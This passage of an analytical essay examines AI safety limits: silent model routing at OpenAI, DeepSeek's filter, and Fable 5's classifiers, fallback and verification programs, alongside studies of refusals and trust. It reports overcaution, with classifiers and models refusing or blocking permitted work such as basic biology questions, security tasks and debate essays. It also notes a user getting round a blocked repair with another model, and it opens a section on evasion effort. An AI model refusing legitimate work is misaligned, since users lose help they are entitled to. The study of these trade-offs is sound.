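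Lex also tried to work out what triggered the switching. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with the chosen model. When Lex first praised the model and called it by a pet name, much the same request went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the system responded to any personal or emotional tone, and accused OpenAI of deceiving its customers. The data is good evidence that the switching happened but much weaker evidence about its cause, because all 48 exchanges came from one user's tests and the two requests differed in their place in the conversation as well as in their tone.

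Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day, confirming that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" (statement preserved by Willison, 2025). It worked on one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley said the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out is a much broader category than the acute distress described in the earlier post.

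Being able to ask ChatGPT about a switch helps only people who already suspect one. Paying subscribers were angry that they had selected one model and received another. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that they couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't clear when it happened. One subscriber called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". OpenAI had a better safety argument than these complaints allow, since a careful model may help someone in distress more than their favorite one would. But OpenAI could still have switched models for that reason and shown a small label under the answer.

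A week later, on October 3, OpenAI also updated the default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update made the model better at recognizing distress and pointing people toward help. More than 170 mental health experts contributed, and the share of responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted dropped by 65% to 80%. Users whose conversations stayed with the default model would now get different answers under the same model name. Those conversations involved no switch between models that could appear in the technical data or be announced in a notice.

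OpenAI repeated much the same sequence with Codex, its coding agent. On February 12, 2026, a subscriber noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different. As the subscriber recounts in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the logs showed that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company attributes such switches to checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity and promises notifications throughout Codex, with a link for users to verify themselves and regain access. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), by the end of April users saw a notice when the system rerouted them and could report mistakes.

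In all three cases, the limit at first acted without notifying users. Two of the limits used classifiers and a change of model, and the developer already had a record of every switch, so it mostly just had to decide to show users a notice. Anthropic couldn't do the same for its hidden limit on frontier-model work, because a notice would have exposed a safeguard that wasn't built to withstand probing. It had to replace the limit with a classifier that could withstand it.

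### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 both in an app and as weights that anyone could download. If someone asked the app about a political topic such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, it might begin to answer, then replace the partial answer with a short apology. People who ran the downloaded weights on other computers avoided the filter that did this. The model still declined some of the same questions, or gave the Chinese government's position, because those limits were in its weights.

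DeepSeek didn't explain the withdrawal in the app, but anyone who watched it happen could infer that something other than the model had removed the answer, since the model hadn't refused to write it. If a filter had checked the whole answer before showing any of it, users would have seen the same apology but no sign that the model had written an answer.

The downloaded model's limits were harder to recognize. An outright refusal was obvious, though the user might not know whether DeepSeek had intended it. An answer that repeated the official position looked like any other answer, and a reader who didn't know the history could take it as complete. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, people could compare the model with and without the app's filter. Users of ChatGPT and Fable 5 can't make this comparison.

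### Openness does not depend on location

These cases don't show that classifiers are generally more or less open than trained-in dispositions. A developer chooses where to put a limit and, separately, whether to tell users when it takes effect.

| | The user can tell that a limit acted | The user can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Fable 5's fallback in Anthropic's apps | ChatGPT's switching in September 2025, unless the user asked |
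| Trained-in disposition | A model that writes the patch and states that it has left out the exploit | A model that gives an official position as if it were the whole answer |

Fable 5's original limit on frontier-model work belongs in the right-hand column but fits neither row, because it changed the main model's answers without relying on that model's training.

Where a safeguard sits affects what a developer can promise users. A classifier's block happens at a definite moment, so Anthropic could tell users of Fable 5 that they would see a notice every time, and engineers can test whether that is true. A trained-in disposition influences every answer to some degree, including many that nobody would call a refusal, and no component records when it changed an answer. A developer can train a model to be open about declining and measure how often it is, but can't guarantee a notice in each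 case.

The main model also can't reliably explain a block. A separate classifier's score doesn't normally become part of the conversation, so if the programmer asks Fable 5 why it stopped, its answer is a guess. Users described Fable reacting to its own cut-off messages, which suggests that it can detect an interruption but not the cause. After a fallback, the question goes to a different model, which may have no information about the interruption. One user quoted in *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* believed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, passes Fable's reasoning to Opus without any notice of the switch. If that user's impression is correct, Opus could end up defending Fable's reasoning as its own.

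A developer could reduce this problem by giving the second model the category that the classifier recorded for the block. Opus could then explain the rule to the programmer and suggest a way to continue. It still couldn't explain why this particular question scored above the threshold, and the developer might not be able to either. A model that declines by itself has seen the question and may have reasoned about the policy before answering. It therefore has more information than a model explaining a classifier's decision, although its explanation can still be wrong.

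## How refusals affect trust in experiments

In experiments, people consistently like a chatbot less after it refuses a request, and the wording of the refusal strongly affects how much less. There is less evidence on trust, because researchers have mostly asked people how satisfied or frustrated they were.

### Five responses to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked chatbots eight questions and received a reason for asking each one. Half the reasons were innocent and half were malicious. For a question about common ways to prevent network intrusions, the participant played either an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker who wanted to get past the defenses.

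GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question in advance. One was a full answer, one was a direct refusal with no reason, and one was a refusal with an explanation. The fourth declined but offered related information (redirection). The fifth, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information but left out the specifics without saying so.

Each participant got four full answers and one of each kind of refusal. For some participants, the chatbots refused the innocent requests and answered the malicious ones, and for the rest they did the opposite. Participants rated each response from 1 to 7 as soon as they had read it. The regression results give these averages:

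| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while a direct refusal lowered it by almost 3.5. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but raised satisfaction by less than a point.

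The kind of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ratings of how ethically appropriate a response was, compared with 0.04% for the user's motive for asking. Zheng and colleagues report an even stronger link between satisfaction and how well a response matched people's expectations. That result is less informative, because participants gave both ratings on the same form and the two questions measure nearly the same thing.

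Motive may have mattered somewhat more than these figures suggest. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people with innocent motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied after a direct refusal than people with malicious ones, but after partial compliance there was almost no difference. These comparisons come from adding up the regression coefficients, which gives the correct average for each group. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but their regression can't support this. It includes the motive, the response and whether the two matched, and because the first two determine the third in this design, the separate coefficients are arbitrary.

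The questions were also very mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. A chatbot that won't answer those looks broken whatever reason it gives. People might be more forgiving if a chatbot declined to write an exploit. Participants were role-playing, so a refusal had no real consequences for them. The survey had no question about trust itself, and the nearest measures were transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again.

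#### Why partial compliance did so well

Partial compliance was the only one of the four refusal types that hid the fact that it was a refusal, yet participants rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason. They couldn't know that a fuller answer existed. Fable 5's original limit on frontier-model work also relied on users not knowing about it, and they were furious when they found out. A rating taken seconds after a vague answer can't measure that later reaction.

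A model trained to give safe-completions could offer the same general help and also state what it had left out, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version. Redirection came closest, since it declined openly and then offered something else. It scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction. Some of that gap may come from refusing openly, and some from offering related information instead of part of the answer.

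In 2025, models seldom gave partial answers of this kind. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last, so training was steering models away from the kind of refusal that users disliked least.

### When refusing increases trust

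Earlier experiments also found that people disliked bare refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports one study on requests that a model couldn't fulfill for technical reasons and another on requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found brief denials with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

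People can also trust a machine more for refusing. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which a robot complied unsafely, refused out of concern for the people it might harm, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for the robot that complied, 6.11 for the one that expressed concern and 6.20 for the one that proposed an alternative.

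These results probably differ from Zheng's because the situations differ. Readers of the scenarios could see that complying was unsafe, and they wanted nothing from the robot. The programmer with the image library wants a flaw fixed and knows the request is innocent, so the same refusal might reassure a bystander but insult the programmer. None of the robots gave a bare refusal, so we also can't tell how much of the trust came from the refusal itself and how much from the considerate way it was given.

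### Explanations and repeated refusals

Users of real products may meet many refusals, and explanations may stop helping after the first few. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 599 people in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each participant saw 18 factual questions, with responses displayed as if a chatbot were typing them. In one group, the chatbot answered every question, half correctly and half with plausible falsehoods. In the other four groups, it refused two or four of the questions, with or without a reason.

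These refusals came from uncertainty, not safety concerns. When the chatbot gave a reason, it was that it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction with the refusals was:

| Refusals among 18 questions | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain with four refusals could easily be chance. People may have become impatient, or the reasons may have become stale, since anyone who got four refusals read each of the two stock phrases twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If staleness is the cause, a classifier notice that repeats the same category every time would have the same problem, and a model that writes a new explanation for each request might avoid it.

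Nahar and colleagues also found no sign that refusing made the chatbot's remaining answers more believable, although a system that admits when it doesn't know something might seem more careful about what it does say. Participants rated the remaining answers about equally accurate in all five groups, and they didn't think the chatbot was more confident in them either.

Refusals didn't noticeably damage people's overall opinion of the chatbot. At the end, participants rated it on 13 items, including how trustworthy and reliable it was and whether they intended to use it again. The combined score did not differ significantly between groups, although with about 120 people per group, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points could have gone undetected. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were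 also somewhat worse at distinguishing correct answers from false ones, so they were among those who most needed the refusals.

It is doubtful how far this applies to safety refusals. A chatbot that declines on safety grounds may seem to suspect the user of something, which could damage its reputation more than admitting ignorance would. There is even less reason to expect a gain in credibility, since refusing to write an exploit is little evidence of whether a model's tax advice is correct.

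Nahar and colleagues measured opinions, not reliance. Participants didn't have to act on an answer, check it or face the consequences of a mistake, so the results can't show whether refusals make people depend on a chatbot more or less.

The experiment also gives a reason to be careful with satisfaction scores. Participants preferred the false answers to the refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences may teach it to guess. The same caution applies to harmful requests. Zheng's participants also preferred full answers when playing someone malicious, so an effective limit will often get a poor rating from the person it stops.

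### Reasons and tone

The largest body of evidence comes from people asking their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see responses from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a trained classifier to sort the responses in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons.

| Response | Won, of all comparisons | Won, against an ordinary answer |
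|---|---|---|
| Refusal on ethical or safety grounds | 8% | 4% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical concern, then an attempt at the task | 38% | 27% |

Ordinary answers won 36% of all their comparisons. The last row suggests that people will put up with a moral remark if help comes with it. Responses that included a moral concern and then attempted the task did far better against ordinary answers than refusals alone.

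Pasch's data can't establish that people resent ethical reasons more than technical ones, because Pasch didn't assign the refusals at random and the two kinds were responses to different questions. The ethical category also includes refusals with no ethical content. Pasch's example is a one-line apology to someone who asked how to hack a computer. Some of the penalty for ethical refusals may therefore be due to curtness. Among ethical refusals, longer ones and ones that stayed closer to the user's topic won more often.

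People also minded a refusal less when it had an obvious justification, though they still seldom preferred it. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and these unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged prompts and 15% for those flagged as illicit. The penalty is probably smaller for someone using a single chatbot, because Arena users often see another model's full answer beside the refusal.

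Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave ethical reasons, which place the fault with the user, and another 23% gave no reason. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologized in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in at most 4% by early 2026. Even when the subject was suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals expressed disapproval. Some attempts at sympathy may make things worse. When asked how to paralyze somebody with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that users can take such a recommendation as a diagnosis.

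Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, closely analyzed chatbots' language and found a similar habit. The refusals opened with an apology and then told users what is "important" and "not appropriate". Later refusals contained fewer apologies, so they may have lectured users without the polite opening.

Neither study asked users what they thought, so the harm to trust is plausible but unmeasured. Tang and colleagues (2026) came closer, with a survey of 53 people and in-depth interviews about refusals in mental health conversations. Users experienced a refusal as part of a longer search for support, and may already have tried a helpline and a friend before the chatbot refused. Rating a single message would miss this. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can describe the experience but can't measure how much different wording would improve it.

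### Whether it matters who refuses

These results favor trained-in dispositions only indirectly, because nobody in Zheng's experiment saw a filter notice. Every response, including the curt ones, appeared to come from the chatbot. Users would probably react to a filter's fixed notice much as they did to the direct refusal it resembles, which scored 2.1 for satisfaction. A trained model can instead give the sort of partial help that scored 4.1.

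The comparison is also between a crude filter and a skillful model. In Li's study, GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, so a trained-in refusal can explain as little as a classifier's notice. A developer can also add a reason to the classifier's notice, or use fallback, which none of these experiments tested.

None of these experiments varied the source of the refusal either, and it appears that no published experiment has. Theory is little help in predicting the result. Li and colleagues draw on research into how people account for their behavior, in which a speaker who cites an outside rule places responsibility on the rule, while one who calls the request wrong places it on the person asking. On that basis, the programmer might resent a filter less than a model, because the filter makes no moral judgment, and might keep trusting the model. But the programmer might equally resent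 being stopped by a system that can't ask what the code is for.

An experiment could test whether the stated source of a refusal affects trust by changing only that source and keeping the request and the wording the same. Suppose participants use an AI assistant to repair a piece of software and are paid for a working repair, so a refusal could cost them money. When details are missing from the answer, all participants read the same sentence saying that those details could help someone attack a computer. One group also reads that the assistant decided to leave them out, a second reads that a separate safety filter removed them, and a third is told nothing about the source.

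The researchers should vary the amount of help separately from whether a filter or the model refuses, so that people in each group get nothing more, a suggestion of where else to look, or a partial repair. Existing products mix the two, since filters tend to send notices and models tend to write paragraphs. This would show whether people object to filters themselves or only to getting so little help from them.

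Participants should rate their trust in the answer, the assistant and the company separately, because a filter might protect trust in the assistant while reducing trust in the company. Researchers should also record behavior, such as how many participants rephrase the request or leave for another product. They could later have the assistant give a wrong answer to see who accepts it without checking.

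The effect of the source may be small, so the groups would need to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is about:

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. In Nahar's study it was 1.4 for satisfaction on the five-point scale. With that value, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 340 people for each stated source, or roughly 1,000 in all. That is about twice the size of Zheng's study, and a company with millions of users could easily run a study that large.

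If the ratings depended on the stated source of the refusal even when the help was identical, developers would have a reason to prefer either classifiers or trained-in refusals on trust grounds alone. If the ratings depended only on the help, a developer could keep its classifiers and improve what people receive when a classifier blocks a request.

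## Who is wrongly blocked and what makes a limit seem fair

Even a very accurate safety classifier mostly blocks people who have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

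Let $h$ be the share of all requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then:

$$\text{innocent share of blocks} = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h)+c\,h}$$

Raising $c$ hardly helps when $h$ is this small. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. To lower that share to 50%, the classifier would have to wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

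A safety margin further increases the share of blocks that are mistakes, because the developer deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The classifier now blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, and 99.8% of its blocks are mistakes. For each extra harmful request it stops, it blocks about 11,000 more harmless ones.

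A limit can be fair even when most of the requests it blocks are innocent. If each of the 5,000 mistakes wastes ten minutes, the total is about 830 hours, which is a small loss if the 95 harmful requests were for help with a weapon. But some people lose far more time than others. Suppose security engineers send 1% of all requests and receive half of the mistaken blocks. The classifier would then stop 2.5% of their requests, about 100 times the rate for everyone else. An engineer who sends 200 requests a day would get five mistaken blocks.

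### Fable 5's mistakes and their reduction

Fable 5's launch in June 2026 is an example of this arithmetic. Its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken blocks, but they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first.

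Anthropic defended the biology limit by saying that good and bad research can look the same. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. People who make live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

The classifiers also stopped questions that raised no such difficulty. Silicon Canals reports that when journalists at The Verge and Business Insider tried the model, "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that a classifier triggered at the start of new Claude Code sessions, even when the researcher typed only "Hello". Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, so other material in those sessions may have triggered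 it, but the researcher had no easy way to find out.

*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collects similar complaints. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the classifiers treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user filed a bug report because Fable 5 wouldn't help edit a résumé for a job in application security. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus. That work is defensive, so the classifiers may have been reacting more to the topic of cybersecurity than to the danger of a request.

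Complaints can't establish an error rate, since few people post about questions that went through. They do suggest that the average of under 5% hid large differences between kinds of work. Independent testers found similar differences. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, and varying rates on other tests.

#### What the later cuts measured

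When Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules in August, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the launch version's biology fallbacks had stopped questions that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

The improvement mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so a virologist with an honest purpose gained much less. Anthropic describes the 85% figure more narrowly in its announcement of Fable 5.1, as a drop in how often the safeguards trigger on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

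Anthropic also describes the 60% drop that came with Fable 5.1 in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, it reports a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives. Further down, it tells Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which would include correct ones. Either way, part of the drop came from the new permission to look for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's definition of "false positive" varies. In August, the company counted a harmless request that fell within the safety margin as a false positive. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude requests that the margin stops on purpose. According to the card, Anthropic chose a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. A user who asks a harmless question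 and gets the weaker model has the same experience under either definition.

### How often the model itself over-refuses

The main model seems to decline very few harmless requests. Before launch, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It declined 0.03% of them, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also responded harmlessly to 97% of a matching set of harmful prompts, so its low refusal rate didn't come from answering everything.

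With its classifiers on, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of the harmless prompts through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. Most of that difference probably comes from the app's standing instructions to be more careful about some subjects. Developers can therefore cause over-refusal without changing the model's weights or a classifier.

The rate could be as low as 0.01%, even though the model's classifiers were triggering in up to one session in 20, because the test prompts covered the topics in Anthropic's usage policy, such as child safety and violent extremism, not the advanced biology and hacking that the new classifiers target. Anthropic also ran the test with model switching on, so a prompt that fell back to Opus and got an answer presumably didn't count as a refusal.

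These percentages can't be compared directly with the share of sessions that fell back, because Anthropic wrote the test prompts, while the sessions came from real users. Still, the model so rarely declined sensitive but harmless prompts that the classifiers, rather than the model, probably caused most of the mistakes people complained about in June.

### What makes people accept enforcement

People may accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. The psychologist Tom Tyler found this in interviews with Chicago residents for his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Their view of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they felt fairly treated, not only on whether they got the outcome they wanted.

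Research on social media has found something similar. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues published a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. More than a third didn't understand why their posts had been removed. Users who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. Other studies of moderation have found that people also want consistency and a chance to appeal.

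#### Known rules

Anthropic's help page gives users a rough idea of what Fable 5's classifiers cover, listing the categories with examples such as building malware and designing molecules. But the company's August announcement describes the rewritten biology rules without printing them, so a student can't tell from it when a question about viruses counts as "virology". Anthropic has some reason to withhold the details, because attackers could use them too.

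Developers publish much more about the dispositions they want, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution for Claude. But these documents rely heavily on judgment, so a programmer who has read them might still not know whether the model will explain a particular flaw.

#### Reasons

A trained model can give users better reasons for a refusal than a classifier can. Anthropic's policy experts reviewed Mythos 5's refusals and found that it often cited the law, practical problems or past cases instead of relying on ethics alone. In one test, a user wanted to infer people's ethnicity from their identity photos and apply different fraud checks to different groups. Mythos 5 replied that the plan was illegal in major jurisdictions, that fraudsters could exploit it, and that it wouldn't fix the problem. The user could check or dispute each of these claims, whereas a notice that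 a cybersecurity classifier blocked a request contains much less to dispute.

But an explanation doesn't necessarily have to come from something that can hold a conversation. In another 2019 study, of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver and colleagues found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over ones from bots. A classifier's notice might work well if it contained enough information, though fewer later removals don't show that users felt fairly treated.

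#### Consistency

A classifier with one threshold for everybody can still seem arbitrary, even though it sounds more consistent than a model that decides case by case. ALICE, a company that tested safeguards very similar to Fable 5's for Anthropic, found that they inconsistently blocked requests on the edge of dual-use work. Legitimate users most need to know what to expect when they make these requests.

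The model is also inconsistent, because two people can send it the same sentence and get different answers depending on what they asked earlier. It is sensible to judge a conversation as a whole, and Anthropic's reviewers praised Mythos 5 for doing so. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to.

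Rules can also vary between products. Mythos 5 tends to give specific advice about illegal drugs when the user seems likely to take them anyway. Before launch, Anthropic changed the app's standing instructions so that Fable 5 would decline to give doses or combinations unless the information could save a life in the moment. Another company's software may not have those instructions, so its users could get the advice from the same model.

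#### Appeal

If Fable 5's classifiers wrongly block a message, the user can edit it and try again, or report the mistake. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise a decision on each report.

The user may also have to pay for the wrongly blocked request. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-model classifiers stop before the answer begins. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. The policy makes sense against an attacker who sends thousands of requests, but charging someone for a mistaken block is hard to defend as fair.

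When a model declines a request, the user can appeal more quickly, by explaining the purpose and asking again. This takes little effort and often clears up a misunderstanding. But the appeal goes back to the same model that refused, and the user usually has nobody else to ask.

Adding a formal appeal may improve perceived legitimacy less than developers hope. In a 2020 experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing a social media platform's automated decisions. None led participants to see the decisions as fairer than they did without an appeal. In their written appeals, participants often challenged the platform's aims, its use of automation and its inconsistency as well as the decision itself. A better appeals process probably won't satisfy an engineer who thinks Anthropic shouldn't restrict AI research.

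### Verified access and its costs

For professionals, the nearest thing to an appeal is to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form, invites people to apply if classifiers have blocked work they believe is legitimate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
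|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | None |

The programmer with the image library can apply for Defense Access, since Anthropic accepts individual maintainers of open-source software. The programmer needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. If Anthropic approves the application, the programmer can confirm that the flaw is real. Building a full exploit requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

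Biologists have had fewer ways to get access. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program in partnership with the US government, and when Fable 5.1 launched, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organizations. OpenAI's program is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but researchers outside these institutions can't use the program to avoid those safeguards.

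These programs can establish whether a person has permission to do the work, but unlike an appeal, they don't examine whether the classifier made a mistake. Verification suits a professional tester, whose request may be dangerous coming from someone else. Someone who was blocked for asking what mitochondria are shouldn't have to prove their identity, and the right remedy for that person was to fix the classifier.

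#### Identity, delay and data

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found a simple one, but a safeguard stopped it during the repair. The engineer was furious at needing approval to protect a service they already controlled. Applying would mean handing over an ID, waiting several business days and giving up data protections, with no guarantee of success. The engineer fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and pointed out that criminals don't apply for permission either.

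The delay is a serious problem when attackers already know about a flaw. A two-day target is reasonable for someone planning next month's tests, but too slow for someone whose service is under attack tonight. Verification works best for people who apply before they need it, but many won't know they need it until a classifier stops them.

Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie used for identity checks. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. Its contract allows Persona to use the data only to verify identity and improve its fraud prevention. Some users still don't trust the arrangement. SC Media reports criticism of Persona's data retention and of its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

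The complaint about data is only partly right. Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse. When it launched Fable 5, it set a 30-day retention period for all traffic on its strongest models, verified or not, and said it would use the data only for safety, including to find false positives. Under the program's current rules, organizations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. But the application form lists organizations with zero data retention as currently ineligible, so an applicant who reads only the form could reasonably conclude that access requires giving up confidentiality.

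Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw approved access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic advises them to do so if they have stronger evidence.

### Who gets to make the rules

Better procedures wouldn't satisfy critics who think a private company shouldn't make these decisions at all. Anthropic writes the rules, runs the classifiers, decides who is exempt and reports how often it makes mistakes. Millions of people who had no say in the rules must follow them. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, called the restrictions "deeply wrong" in a post reproduced by Reece (2026). He objected that AI companies had built on open research, such as the Transformer and GPT-2, and were now limiting other people's research.

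The objection is strongest where a limit also protects the company's business. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, accepts the split between a restricted model and a guarded public one as reasonable while security teams prepare. But it objects to the limit on building frontier models, even when users are notified. It compares this limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's, or Google refusing to return search results about how to start a rival company.

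The verification programs don't lift this limit, because the cybersecurity program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards and the life sciences program changes only the life sciences ones. An engineer wrongly blocked by the frontier-model classifier can send feedback or accept the weaker model, and may be charged for the blocked request.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that releasing a dangerous model without limits is also a decision made on everyone else's behalf. The people who might die in a biological weapons attack have no more say than the users do. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help unavailable elsewhere.

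Users also have alternatives, which they wouldn't have if a government had made the rule. Anthropic itself soon offered one, Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that this model costs half as much per token as Fable 5, beats it on several tests and doesn't fall back when asked about biology. A researcher who dislikes Fable 5's limits can switch to Opus 5 or to another company's model. Switching helps less if the best models all have similar limits.

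The reply is convincing for biology and cybersecurity. The possible harm is severe, tests provide evidence that the model could contribute to it, and Anthropic loses business when it blocks paying customers. The case is much weaker for frontier-model work, because Anthropic writes in the system card that it remains "uncertain about the severity" of the risks from speeding up other developers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* infers that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. That worry could be about both safety and business, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. An access program for AI researchers, run by someone who doesn't compete with them, would remove much of the suspicion.

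#### Values that nobody can be exempted from

Trained-in dispositions are also private rules, and they attract less attention because users seldom see a notice they could complain about. In Anthropic's tests of political even-handedness, Fable 5 declined requests for one-sided essays more often than other recent models did, though it rarely refused outright. A student on a debating team who asks it for a one-sided essay in favor of a wealth tax might instead get a short outline followed by counterarguments, or a balanced overview.

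Anthropic found that the model usually treated both sides of an issue alike, so this isn't evidence of political favoritism. It ran the test with standing instructions that ask for even-handedness, so training may not be the only cause. But the student asked for a persuasive essay, an ordinary assignment, and got something that reflects Anthropic's view of how an AI system should handle politics. The student gets no fallback notice, and debaters have no verification program to apply to.

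Unlike someone blocked by a classifier, the student can explain the assignment and ask again. Companies that build on a model can also often change its defaults with their own instructions. If neither works, the student can only complain to the developer, which can exempt one person from a classifier more easily than from a trained-in refusal.

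## How much effort evasion takes

Users who can't get an exemption from a limit may try to evade it, as attackers do from the start. A fair test of how much effort classifiers add to evasion would compare attempts on the same model with classifiers on and off, keep the attackers, tasks and definition of success the same, and record the hours spent. Without these controls, a low success rate could just mean that the model was too weak for the tasks or that the attackers were unskilled. No published test of human attackers seems to meet all these conditions, though two automated comparisons come close.

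### Same model, same requests

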